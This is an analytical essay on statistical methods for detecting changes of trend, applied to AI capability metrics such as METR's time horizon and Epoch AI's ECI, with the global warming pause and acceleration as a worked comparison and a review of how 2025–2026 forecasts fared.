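Damping has also worked well on data that include changes of regime. Castle and colleagues recommend it even though they dismiss theoretical results that assume a series' statistical properties stay the same over time (stationarity). They argue that economic series undergo small shocks regularly and large breaks occasionally.

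Discarding the old data would leave the forecaster with a single noisy year. The Kalman filter instead keeps the older years but gives them less weight. With the gain of 0.28 from the AI example, data more than five years old receive 19% of the total weight. An analyst who is confident that an event changed the growth rate can also increase P at that date. The filter will then respond strongly to the next few observations before returning to its usual gain.

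Forecasters can also start the baseline later, but this choice can matter more than w. On METR's newer task suite, growth has been 1.86 doublings a year since 2019 and 2.79 since 2023. With a recent rate of 3.0 doublings a year and a w of 0.31, the 2019 baseline gives a doubling time of 5.4 months and the 2023 baseline gives 4.2 months. The 4.2-month result is weaker evidence of fast growth than it looks, because the calculation counts the recent fast year twice if the baseline period includes it.

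The record is also too short to show how much the underlying rate normally varies. Suppose a forecaster divides a metric's history into four periods and finds that their growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.4. Even if each period's rate were known exactly, a 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.23 to 1.5. For one fast year with an s of 0.6, w could then be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. The estimated doubling time could range from 6.4 months, barely shorter than the long-run figure, to 4.3 months, close to the recent one.

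## Testing for a change of trend

If the growth rate stays constant for years and then jumps, a shrinkage estimate may be close to neither the old rate nor the new one, so a forecaster also needs to know how likely it is that the rate has jumped. Statisticians call such a jump a structural break or a change point and have several tests for it. Epoch AI used tests of this kind to look for an acceleration in AI metrics. Most of these tests compare one straight line through the whole series with two lines, one before a certain date and one after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when nothing has changed, so each test requires the fit to improve by some minimum amount, and the tests differ mainly in that amount.

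### When the date is known

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It is meant for a date that the analyst chose without looking at the scores, such as the date of a new law. The analyst fits a single line to all the scores, then separate lines to the scores before and after the date. Let S₁ be the sum of the squared distances from the scores to the single line, and S₂ the same sum for the two lines. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the test statistic as

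F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] ÷ [S₂/(n − 2k)]

where n is the number of scores and k is the number of values that define a line, which is two (a level and a slope). F compares the improvement from each extra value with the scatter that remains, and it is usually close to 1 if nothing changed. With ten models, chance alone pushes F above 5.1 only 5% of the time. To get there, the second line must eliminate 63% of S₁. With twenty models the threshold is 3.6, and eliminating 31% is enough.

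A high F can mean that the level jumped, the slope changed, or both. It may also reflect a change at a different date from the one tested, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. An analyst willing to rule out a jump in level can make the two lines meet at the tested date, which leaves one extra value to estimate instead of two.

With few models, the test will usually miss a real change. Suppose companies release six models a year, scores scatter by half a doubling as in the earlier example, and the growth rate rises by one doubling a year halfway through the series. A test that uses joined lines and the correct date detects this change about half the time with twenty models but only about 10% of the time with ten, so a negative result from ten models is almost no evidence that the rate was steady. Economists face the same difficulty even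 with much longer records. Elliott and Müller cite estimated shifts in monetary policy that were large enough to matter economically but that a formal test would detect less than 25% of the time.

### When the date comes from the data

People usually notice a break on a chart first and test it afterwards. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the largest F will get an F above the usual 5% threshold much more than 5% of the time, even when the trend is steady. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed using this largest F as the test statistic, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large it has to be for a break to be significant. For a change in a single coefficient, Zivot gives a 5% threshold of 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a known date. The estimated change therefore has to reach 2.97 standard errors instead of 1.96, which lowers the chance of detecting the change in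 the twenty-model example from about half to about a quarter.

These thresholds were derived for long series and are too low for short ones. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a forecasting model for US GDP for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. According to the long-series theory, a result as large as his would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. When he simulated many series without a break, using the scatter in the real data, the figure rose to 10.6%. He had about 200 quarters of data, ten times as many points as a typical capability trend. Boldea and Hall recommend always taking the threshold from simulations like these.

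The tests are weakest at the end of the series, which Hansen calls a critical period for forecasting. Analysts normally don't test for breaks in the first and last 15% of the data, because one of the lines would depend on too few points. With twenty models, that excludes any break among the last three, or roughly the last half-year. Andrews later designed an end-of-series test that compares the errors of the newest points with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. But if six of the twenty models come from the latest year, there are only nine earlier stretches, and they overlap. In a steady series, the latest year would be the most unusual of the ten stretches about one time in ten by chance.

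The estimated date of a break can also be very imprecise. Hansen's best estimate for the GDP model was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller developed another method because the first gives intervals that are too narrow when breaks are small. Their interval ran from 1981 to 2011, starting just after the best estimate and continuing to the end of the data. An analyst who looks for a cause near the estimated date may be looking in the wrong year.

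### Penalising extra parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does not use a significance threshold. It scores each curve by its fit and adds a penalty for every parameter:

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

L is the likelihood, meaning how probable the observed scores are according to the fitted curve. The number of parameters is p, and the curve with the lower BIC wins. If errors follow a bell curve, −2 ln L is n ln(S/n) plus a constant, where S is the sum of squared distances. Two joined lines have two more parameters than a single line, the change of slope and its date, so they win if

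n ln(S₁/S₂) > 2 ln n.

Boldea and Hall report that a break date needs a larger penalty than an ordinary parameter, because choosing the date makes it easier to fit noise. One version of the BIC triples the penalty for the date. The table shows how much of S₁ the second line must remove under each rule. The two lines are joined in every case.

| Rule for accepting a break | Ten models | Twenty models |
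|---|---|---|
| 5% test, date known in advance | 44% | 21% |
| 5% test, date chosen from the data | at least 56% | at least 34% |
| Ordinary BIC | 37% | 26% |
| BIC with a triple penalty for the date | 60% | 45% |

With ten models, the ordinary BIC accepts a break more easily than a test at a date chosen in advance, even though the analyst using the BIC has searched for the best date, so it will often find breaks in steady series. The real change in the earlier example would typically remove about 18% of S₁ with ten models and 25% with twenty. Every rule would usually miss it with ten models, and usually only the test with a known date would detect it with twenty.

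### Predicting data the curve has not seen

A flexible curve can fit the past well by following its noise, so analysts also check how well a curve predicts scores that they did not use to fit it. Zivot describes a second test by Chow, which extends a line from the earlier data and compares the prediction errors with the size they should have. If scores scatter independently by σ, the prediction error for a model released at date t has a standard deviation of

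σ × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

The first term is the new model's scatter around the line. The second comes from uncertainty about the line's height, and the third from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the prediction is.

If a line is fitted to 18 models over three years, and the models scatter around it by half a doubling, its typical error one year ahead is 0.61 doublings. A new model would then have to miss the line by 1.2 doublings to fall outside the 95% range. If growth had risen by one doubling a year at the end of the three years, a new model one year later would be on average only 1.0 doublings above the line, which is within that range. After two years the average gap would be 2.0 doublings, which is more than the 1.3 then needed to fall outside the range.

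The result also depends on where the analyst splits the data. In one of Zivot's simulated series, the average level jumps after 100 of 200 points. The test statistic was 9.1 when he used the first 100 points to predict the rest, but only 1.06, no more than chance would produce, when he used the first 175 to predict the last 25. The second fit already included 75 points from after the jump. With ten or twenty models, holding back a quarter leaves only two to five predictions to judge. The models held back should be the latest ones rather than a random selection, because a curve that predicts well between known points may still extrapolate badly.

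A forecaster who detects a break still has to decide which forecast to make. Boot and Pick (2017) note that forecasters who use a test to choose between the old and new data can do much worse than those who use shrinkage.

### The odds of a break

A significance test gives the chance of seeing such unusual data if nothing has changed. The probability that something has changed also depends on how common breaks are and how large they tend to be. Bayes' theorem combines these:

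odds of a break after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there was a break than if there wasn't. Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1 against a break, which is a probability of 20%. If there is a break, the change of slope follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 doubling a year. As in the shrinkage example, growth has been 3.0 doublings a year instead of the usual 1.71, an excess x of 1.29. If s is the standard error of that excess, then

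Bayes factor = s/√(s² + 1) × exp[(x²/2) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + 1))].

With one year of data, s is 0.6 and the Bayes factor is 2.8. The odds against a break fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, so the probability of a break is 41%. The same result would be significant at the 5% level in a standard test, because the excess is more than twice its standard error. With two years of data, s falls to 0.23 and the excess is 5.6 standard errors, which makes a break almost certain.

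That near-certainty depends on random scatter being the only alternative to a break. Suppose a temporary cause, such as a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, could also have shifted growth for both years, typically by 0.5 doublings a year. This adds 0.25 to s² throughout the formula, and the probability of a break falls to 50%.

| Data | Possible temporary causes (standard deviation 0.5) | Bayes factor | Probability of a break |
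|---|---|---|---|
| One year | None | 2.8 | 41% |
| One year | One that lasts all year | 1.4 | 26% |
| Two years | None | about 690,000 | over 99.99% |
| Two years | A new, unrelated one each year | 21 | 84% |
| Two years | One that lasts both years | 4.0 | 50% |
| Perfectly measured | One that lasts throughout | 6.4 | 62% |

Tests rule out random scatter sooner than they rule out a temporary cause. As long as a single temporary cause could have lasted for the whole period of fast growth, even perfect measurements can't raise the probability that the trend has changed above 62%. It can go higher only if fast growth outlasts any plausible temporary cause, or if other evidence rules out such a cause.

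The result also depends on the starting odds. If the odds were even and scatter were the only alternative, one fast year would give a 74% probability of a break in the trend. But starting at 4 to 1 against may already overstate the chance of a break. Someone who expects one break in any five-year period with a probability of 20%, and has seen none in the first four years, should start the fifth at 20 to 1 against. The same fast year would then give a probability of 12%. Starting with these longer odds is the Bayesian equivalent of using a stricter threshold when the date of the break is chosen from the data.

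### The warming pause that wasn't

Global temperature is a good test case because scientists have debated first a slowdown and then an acceleration, using records that go back to the 19th century. The *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put warming at 0.05 °C per decade for 1998–2012, compared with 0.12 °C for 1951–2012. The 90% interval for the shorter period ran from −0.05 to 0.15 °C per decade, so it included both no warming and the long-run rate.

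The shorter period began with a strong El Niño, which made its first year unusually warm. For 15-year periods starting in 1995, 1996 and 1997, the IPCC gave trends of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.07 °C per decade. Moving the start from 1998 to 1996 nearly tripled the trend.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2011) had tried to remove the effects of temporary causes directly. They modelled temperature from 1979 to 2010 as a straight line plus the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output, each of which scientists measure independently. They estimated the size and delay of each effect and subtracted all three from five temperature records. According to Skeptical Science's *Foster and Rahmstorf Measure the Global Warming Signal*, the three effects explained the departures from a steady warming trend. El Niño had the largest influence on short-term variations and the sun by far the smallest.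 In all five adjusted records, the two hottest years were 2009 and 2010, more than ten years into the supposed pause.

Measurement error also played a part. In 2015, Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) corrected the agency's record for changes in how ships and buoys measure sea temperature. Buoys read slightly colder than ships, and their share of the measurements had been growing, which made the ocean seem to warm more slowly than it did. The corrections roughly doubled NOAA's trend for 1998–2012, from about 0.04 to 0.09 °C per decade. As with METR's new task suite, revised measurements changed the recent trend much more than the long-run one.

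The same year, Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell searched four global temperature records for changes in the warming rate (*Change points of global temperature*, 2015). They found changes around 1912, 1940 and 1970, but none since. Forcing an extra change in 1998 or 2001 made little difference to the fitted lines.

Cahill and colleagues also tested whether their method could have detected a pause so soon by simulating 100 versions of the record in which warming stopped completely in 1998. The method found the change in 92% of them, so finding no change in the real record is good evidence against a complete stop. A partial slowdown would have been harder to detect, so the result doesn't show that the rate was exactly constant.

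The assumption that an unexplained deviation would fade was correct here. A forecaster who projected the 1998–2012 rate would have badly underestimated later warming; 2023 and 2024 were the hottest years on record.

### Has warming accelerated?

By 2023, the debate was whether warming had sped up. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) searched four temperature records up to 2023 and detected no change in the warming rate after the 1970s. In HadCRUT, the British record, the most likely date for a change was 2012. The rate was 0.19 °C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and 0.29 °C per decade afterwards, an increase of 53%.

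That difference was 1.53 standard errors. The threshold for detecting a change would have been 2.01 if scientists had known the date in advance, but it was 3.11 because Beaulieu and colleagues had searched for the date. The recent rate would have had to be 0.39 °C per decade, about double the earlier one, to reach that threshold. The result doesn't rule out an acceleration. In a UC Santa Cruz (2024) news article, Beaulieu said that "we can't statistically detect it yet". Her team calculated that a 35% increase around 2010 would become detectable only in about 2035.

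They also showed how easily the wrong method can produce a break. When they treated each year's error as independent of the last, they found several changes in trend after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012, but they rejected this fit because its errors were strongly correlated. In all four records, 2023 was above the 95% range predicted by their fitted trend, but one extreme year at the end of a series was not enough to establish a new slope.

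In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf repeated the search with data up to 2024. Without adjustments, they also found no significant change. After they removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, they found an acceleration beginning in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in all five records they used. In 2011, they had used the same method and found steady warming. Without the data from 2023 and 2024, the change was significant in only two of the five records, so it took about ten years to confirm.

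The size of the acceleration is less certain. Foster and Rahmstorf put current warming at 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the record, when they fitted a sudden change of slope. They got 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade with a smoothly accelerating curve. They note that the two curves can't both be right, and that a straight line fitted to the last ten years agrees better with the sudden change.

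A more basic problem is that the adjustments are estimates. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests ignore this uncertainty, which makes the confidence levels too high. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in the adjusted data. In the climate models that Lenssen examined, warming rose on average from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025. But the results of individual simulations overlapped so much that a single run, like the single real climate, might not clearly show the change.

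Scientists quoted in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* still disagreed. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, was not sure that warming had accelerated. Another said that most researchers now accept that it has, but that nobody knows how much of the acceleration is natural variability and how much is a lasting response to human activity.

The evidence favours a real acceleration in global warming, probably smaller than the highest estimates. A forecaster who kept assuming the old rate until the unadjusted data proved it wrong would still be using it, more than a decade after the change probably began. Foster and Rahmstorf detected the acceleration sooner because they could measure the main temporary causes and subtract their effects. AI forecasters usually can't do the same, because companies don't regularly publish figures such as the computing power they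 use for reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from outside the series

A cause with a known date lets the analyst test a single date with the lower threshold, and it can justify higher starting odds that the trend changed. But evidence other than the chart must identify the cause and its date, because AI companies release so many models and methods that one of them will fall close to any break on a chart.

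The date of a change in trend can also rule out a cause. Air pollution cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, and the leading explanation for faster warming is that this pollution has fallen. Rules that cut the sulphur in ship fuel took effect worldwide in 2020, too late to have started an acceleration in 2013 or 2014. China's earlier cuts in air pollution fit that date better.

A theory that predicts the size of a change in advance deserves more credit when a change of that size appears. The Bayesian example allowed for a break of almost any size in either direction, and one fast year gave a 41% probability that a break had occurred. If someone had instead predicted an increase of about 1.3 doublings a year, give or take 0.2, the Bayes factor would have been nearly 10 and the probability about 70%.

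For temperature, Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that the heating effect of human activity grew by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s, mainly because pollution fell. If warming sped up in proportion, its rate would have risen from just under 0.2 °C per decade to nearly 0.3 °C. That is close to the climate models' average but below the 0.34 to 0.42 °C that Foster and Rahmstorf get by fitting a sudden change of slope. Either the fall in pollution had a larger effect than this rough calculation implies, or some of the recent warming has another, possibly temporary, cause.

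Several metrics give stronger evidence of a break in trend than one does if their errors are independent. Suppose two metrics each show an excess of 1.29 doublings after one year, with a standard error of 0.6. If scatter is the only other possible explanation, the probability of a break rises from 41% with one metric to 83% with both. If the same temporary cause could also have affected both metrics, the probability rises only from 26% to 35%.

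The five temperature records measure the same weather and share many of the same thermometers, so their agreement mostly rules out mistakes in processing the data. Satellites provide more independent evidence by measuring how much more energy the Earth absorbs than it gives off, and Beaulieu and colleagues cite research that links an increase in this imbalance to faster warming. METR's time horizon and the ECI have a similar overlap. They use different methods but largely the same AI models, so a temporary boost to those models would raise both. Forecasters who suspect that reinforcement learning caused a temporary speed-up would learn more from a metric that reinforcement learning affects less, such as performance on work that a program can't grade.

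## The 2024 speed-up in AI metrics and the forecasts that discounted it

The first sign that AI progress had sped up in 2024 came in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon metric. Their main estimate was that it doubled every seven months, but they added that growth might have accelerated in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster figure, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Forecasters had good reasons to stay close to seven months, but the faster growth had not faded by late 2026.

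### A break in April 2024

By December 2025, Epoch AI had enough data to test formally for a speed-up. It re-estimated the ECI for 149 models released over four years, 17 of which had set a new record. It then fitted two joined lines to the records, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The index grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

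The size of the change was uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio of the two growth rates ran from 1.3 to 3.1. When it resampled the records 2,000 times, a two-line model scored better on the BIC than a one-line model in about 80% of the samples.

Epoch AI's figures imply that using two lines instead of one reduced the sum of squared distances from the fit by about 42%. With 17 models, the ordinary BIC requires a 28% reduction to favor a break. A 5% test with the date chosen from the data requires at least 39%, and the BIC with a triple penalty for the date requires 49%. The break passed the first test easily, was borderline on the second and failed the third. Epoch AI also converted the BIC scores into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of a break. Someone who initially put the odds at 4 to 1 against a break would then give it a 59% probability.

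The estimate of the old growth rate was less well supported than the estimate of the new one. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those were from before 2023, when few benchmarks covered each model. The record also rose by less than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. A forecaster who looked only at that period would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, just before it sped up.

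In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study how soon the index could detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities improved steadily until a chosen year and faster after it, generated benchmark scores for them, and tried to detect the acceleration from the scores alone. They detected it 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, and a fourfold one took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one. In the formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, by contrast, doubling the size of a change cuts the time needed to detect it by 37%.

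The real speed-up was probably closer to the slower case, in which only some models accelerate. Epoch AI later found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while non-reasoning models had improved by 6.

### What the date says about the cause

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break, March 2023 to August 2024, also ended before that release.

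An independent analyst found a similar range of dates for the speed-up in METR's time horizon by removing a random fifth of the models, refitting two joined lines, and repeating this thousands of times. The median date was 2024.31 (late April 2024), with a 5th percentile of 2023.0 and a 95th of 2024.36 (mid-May 2024). Epoch AI's estimate for the time horizon, October 2024, is well outside that range. Removing models at random shows how much the date depends on individual models, but not how much it depends on the analyst's other choices, such as which models to include.

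These dates may be too early, because the fit uses joined lines, which cannot show a sudden jump. If there was a jump, the fit has to start the faster line before it to reach the right height afterward. So reasoning models could still be the cause, even though most of the dates, taken literally, would rule them out.

Epoch AI's later data suggest how large this effect could be. In September 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI, about 4 points above the best non-reasoning model, which scored 132.7. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the line for non-reasoning models by 6, so the gap shrinks by 8 points for each year back in time. The lines therefore meet half a year earlier, in March 2024. That is within weeks of the dates that the joined lines gave, even though this scenario assumes no change until September.

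Companies may already have been using more reinforcement learning on programming tasks before o1-preview, so an early break date is compatible with reasoning models being the cause, but it doesn't show that they were. Epoch AI notes that models began to produce long chains of reasoning in the same few months as companies increased reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each answer. Because the possible break dates span more than a year, we can't separate these causes using a chart. The difference matters for forecasts because some of these causes could run out sooner than others.

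### Four metrics and eight curves

The December analysis compared two joined lines with only one alternative, a single straight line. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the benchmark WeirdML. One curve was a straight line, another allowed a single bend, and a third fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

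Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Before seeing the results, it chose the error in predictions up to six months ahead as its main measure. It also prepared the data in four ways, because companies that release models more often can appear to be making faster progress. To avoid this, one version filled in a score for every day between releases.

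For three of the metrics, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. This combines a level shift with a trend break, so Greenblatt's one-time bump could have been real but only part of the explanation. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

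The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. In mid-2024, no company had released reasoning models, so a forecaster could not have fitted a separate line to them. The result is good evidence that growth changed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change from the earlier scores.

On WeirdML, the straight line fit the data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, WeirdML could show whether the speed-up extends beyond the work companies train for. But it has only about one year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves the old growth rate very uncertain.

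Suppose WeirdML scores scatter as much as in the earlier worked example, with six releases in the year before the change and nine in the 18 months after it. If the growth rate doubled from 1.71 to 3.42 doublings a year, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors. That is less than the 2.97 needed to detect a change when its date is chosen from the data, so a test would miss the change more often than not. The WeirdML result is therefore weak evidence that progress on WeirdML stayed at its old pace.

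### Growth since the tests

Scores from 2026 provide a better test of the December break, because Epoch AI had not used them to find it. Between 11 December 2025 and 9 June 2026, the ECI record rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a gain of 7.4 points. The faster growth rate would have produced a gain of 7.6 points and the old rate 4.1. The result closely matches the faster rate, but each score has an error of a few points, so six months of data are not enough to establish which rate is right.

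Year-to-year comparisons would have been misleading here too. The record rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and by 12.4 in 2025, a quarter less, but it then rose by about 15 points a year.

OpenAI's models set three of the four records in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the last. So the separate speed-up at Anthropic, which METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains little of the frontier's growth in those months.

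METR's estimates of the doubling time also got shorter. The January revision had already cut the doubling time since 2023 to 131 days. After METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it fell to 123 days, with an interval of 100 to 149, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*. A seven-month doubling time, about 213 days, is far outside that interval. The newsletter itself also calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the previous six months alone, which would mean eight doublings a year, or 256-fold growth.

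In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months (about 110 days), or roughly tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had reported the same pace after the January revision and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

METR had changed its tasks again, so the drop in doubling time from 123 days to 110 may come from the tasks rather than the models. The much larger difference between seven months and 3.6 months is harder to explain by a change in tasks. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also could not have sped up growth after early 2025, because the best models were already past it.

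### A curve that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and estimated that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

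A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the claim is easy to test. On METR's newer tasks, the best horizons around that date were 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, so the ceiling should be between four and seven hours. The paper is dated 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, or just over seven without the public tasks. The simple sigmoid failed within months, since even the bottom of METR's interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours.

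The sigmoid had fitted the earlier data very well, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes instead of doublings, which gives the strongest models nearly all the influence. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes by 10% adds 262 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds only 29. METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, where the GPT-4 error would count far more. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference means the two curves are not directly comparable. They also acknowledge that they tested the sigmoid only on the data used to fit it.

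Their second model is harder to dismiss. It separates the abilities of the underlying language model from the gains due to reasoning:

horizon = c × base × (1 + k × reasoning)

Here c and k are constants, and base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid, with inflection points in November 2024 for base and June 2026 for reasoning. This model and METR's exponential curve give similar horizons until about July 2026, after which the exponential gives longer ones. After its inflection point, the reasoning term can at most double, so growth must slow unless companies find another source of gains.

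Ge and colleagues also proved that a series of technologies, each following a sigmoid, can together produce roughly exponential growth until the last one reaches its inflection point. In the simplified model they used for the proof, the technologies' contributions multiply, and growth on a logarithmic chart can slow but never speed up. In the fitted model, reasoning starts as a small addition to the base, so the model can reproduce the 2024 acceleration and still predict a plateau.

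METR's 3.6-month estimate shows no slowdown, but only a few months of data come from after July 2026, and METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used earlier in the year. The second model therefore remains possible. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their forecast depends on there being no new breakthrough as large as reasoning, and METR's chart can't show whether that condition holds.

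### Slower progress inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he inferred from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, he calculated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks.

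A gap of this size matters to anyone using METR's chart to predict when AI will do a researcher's job, but a constant gap would not change the growth rate.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But over four months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 1.5-fold and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold, a difference of only about half a doubling. If each of the two measurements is typically wrong by half a doubling, the standard error of the growth between them is 0.7 doublings. Even zero growth would then be less than two standard errors below the growth expected at the faster pace.

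OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives a different impression over a longer period. It estimates that agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. If success fell with task length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's tests, that improvement would equal about 1.5 doublings in task length over seven months, or one every 4.7 months. The conversion is rough, and the report's figures measure success on tasks of a fixed length rather than the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would make progress look slower.

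Naam's doubts about benchmarks are reasonable. He points out that automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding of acceleration. Many internal tasks are hard to grade with a program, so they could eventually provide the independent evidence that forecasters lack. For now, the series is too short to show whether growth on such work has sped up, slowed down or stayed the same.

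### How the forecasters did

The table shows the horizon that each of several growth rates would produce by the end of 2026, starting from five hours in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra forecast the horizon directly, so the table lists the growth rate her forecast implies.

| Forecast or estimate | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
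| METR's original trend | 7 months | 1.7 | 18 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 5.8 months | 2.1 | 24 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 5.6 months | 2.1 | 26 hours |
| AI Futures Project, earlier estimate | 5.5 months | 2.2 | 26 hours |
| AI Futures Project, later estimates | 4.5 and 4 months | 2.7 and 3.0 | 38 and 49 hours |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 64 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 2.9 months | 4.1 | 114 hours |

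METR's figure of 3.6 months is an imperfect standard for judging the forecasts, because it comes from a changed set of tasks and doesn't measure growth since each forecast separately. By that standard, every forecast that leaned towards the longer trend was too slow, but all of them were closer than the original trend. The fastest estimate in the table was too fast, and the newsletter's figure of 45.5 days would have led to a horizon of more than 2,000 hours.

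Before 2025, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, found some of the arguments for very fast growth reasonably compelling. Under that prediction, large-scale reinforcement learning might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. He then settled on a doubling time of about 170 days.

Six months later, it was still unclear whether he was right. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates implied a doubling time of 104 days. Excluding the public tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6, and with GPT-5's left unchanged, the doubling time was about 180 days, close to his forecast. By November the evidence was against him. If growth continues at METR's latest pace until August 2027, when his two-year forecast ends, the horizon will be about five times as long as he expected.

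His error came partly from too much shrinkage and partly from data that understated recent growth. Even if he had given the 2025 pace full weight, he would have forecast a doubling time of 135 days, still slower than 110. On METR's revised tasks, growth was 1.86 doublings a year since 2019 and 4.1 since 2024. Applying his weight of 0.4 to the recent rate gives 2.76 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

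The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reached nearly the same conclusion. It replaced its 5.5-month estimate with estimates of 4 and 4.5 months. In the earlier shrinkage example, the estimated doubling time fell from 5.7 months after one fast year to 4.5 after two, so the method produces a revision of about this size when fast growth persists.

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours. At a little less than two doublings a year, it would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

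On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She also considered evidence from outside METR's suite, such as agents that had written a browser or a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Growing from 12 hours to 100 by then requires a doubling time of about 3.5 months, almost the same as METR's estimate in November.

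Her two forecasts may never be scored exactly, because METR has too few long tasks to measure such horizons precisely. But 24 hours was probably too low by mid-year. Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher on the ECI in June than Opus 4.5 had in November. At Epoch AI's original rate of 5 points per doubling, that gain would raise a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to about 30 hours.

### Wrong, or held too strongly?

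In March 2025, it was reasonable to forecast a doubling time close to seven months, because the faster estimate came from six models and could easily have had a temporary cause. A forecaster who gave a lasting change a 20 or 30% probability did not make a mistake just because the change lasted.

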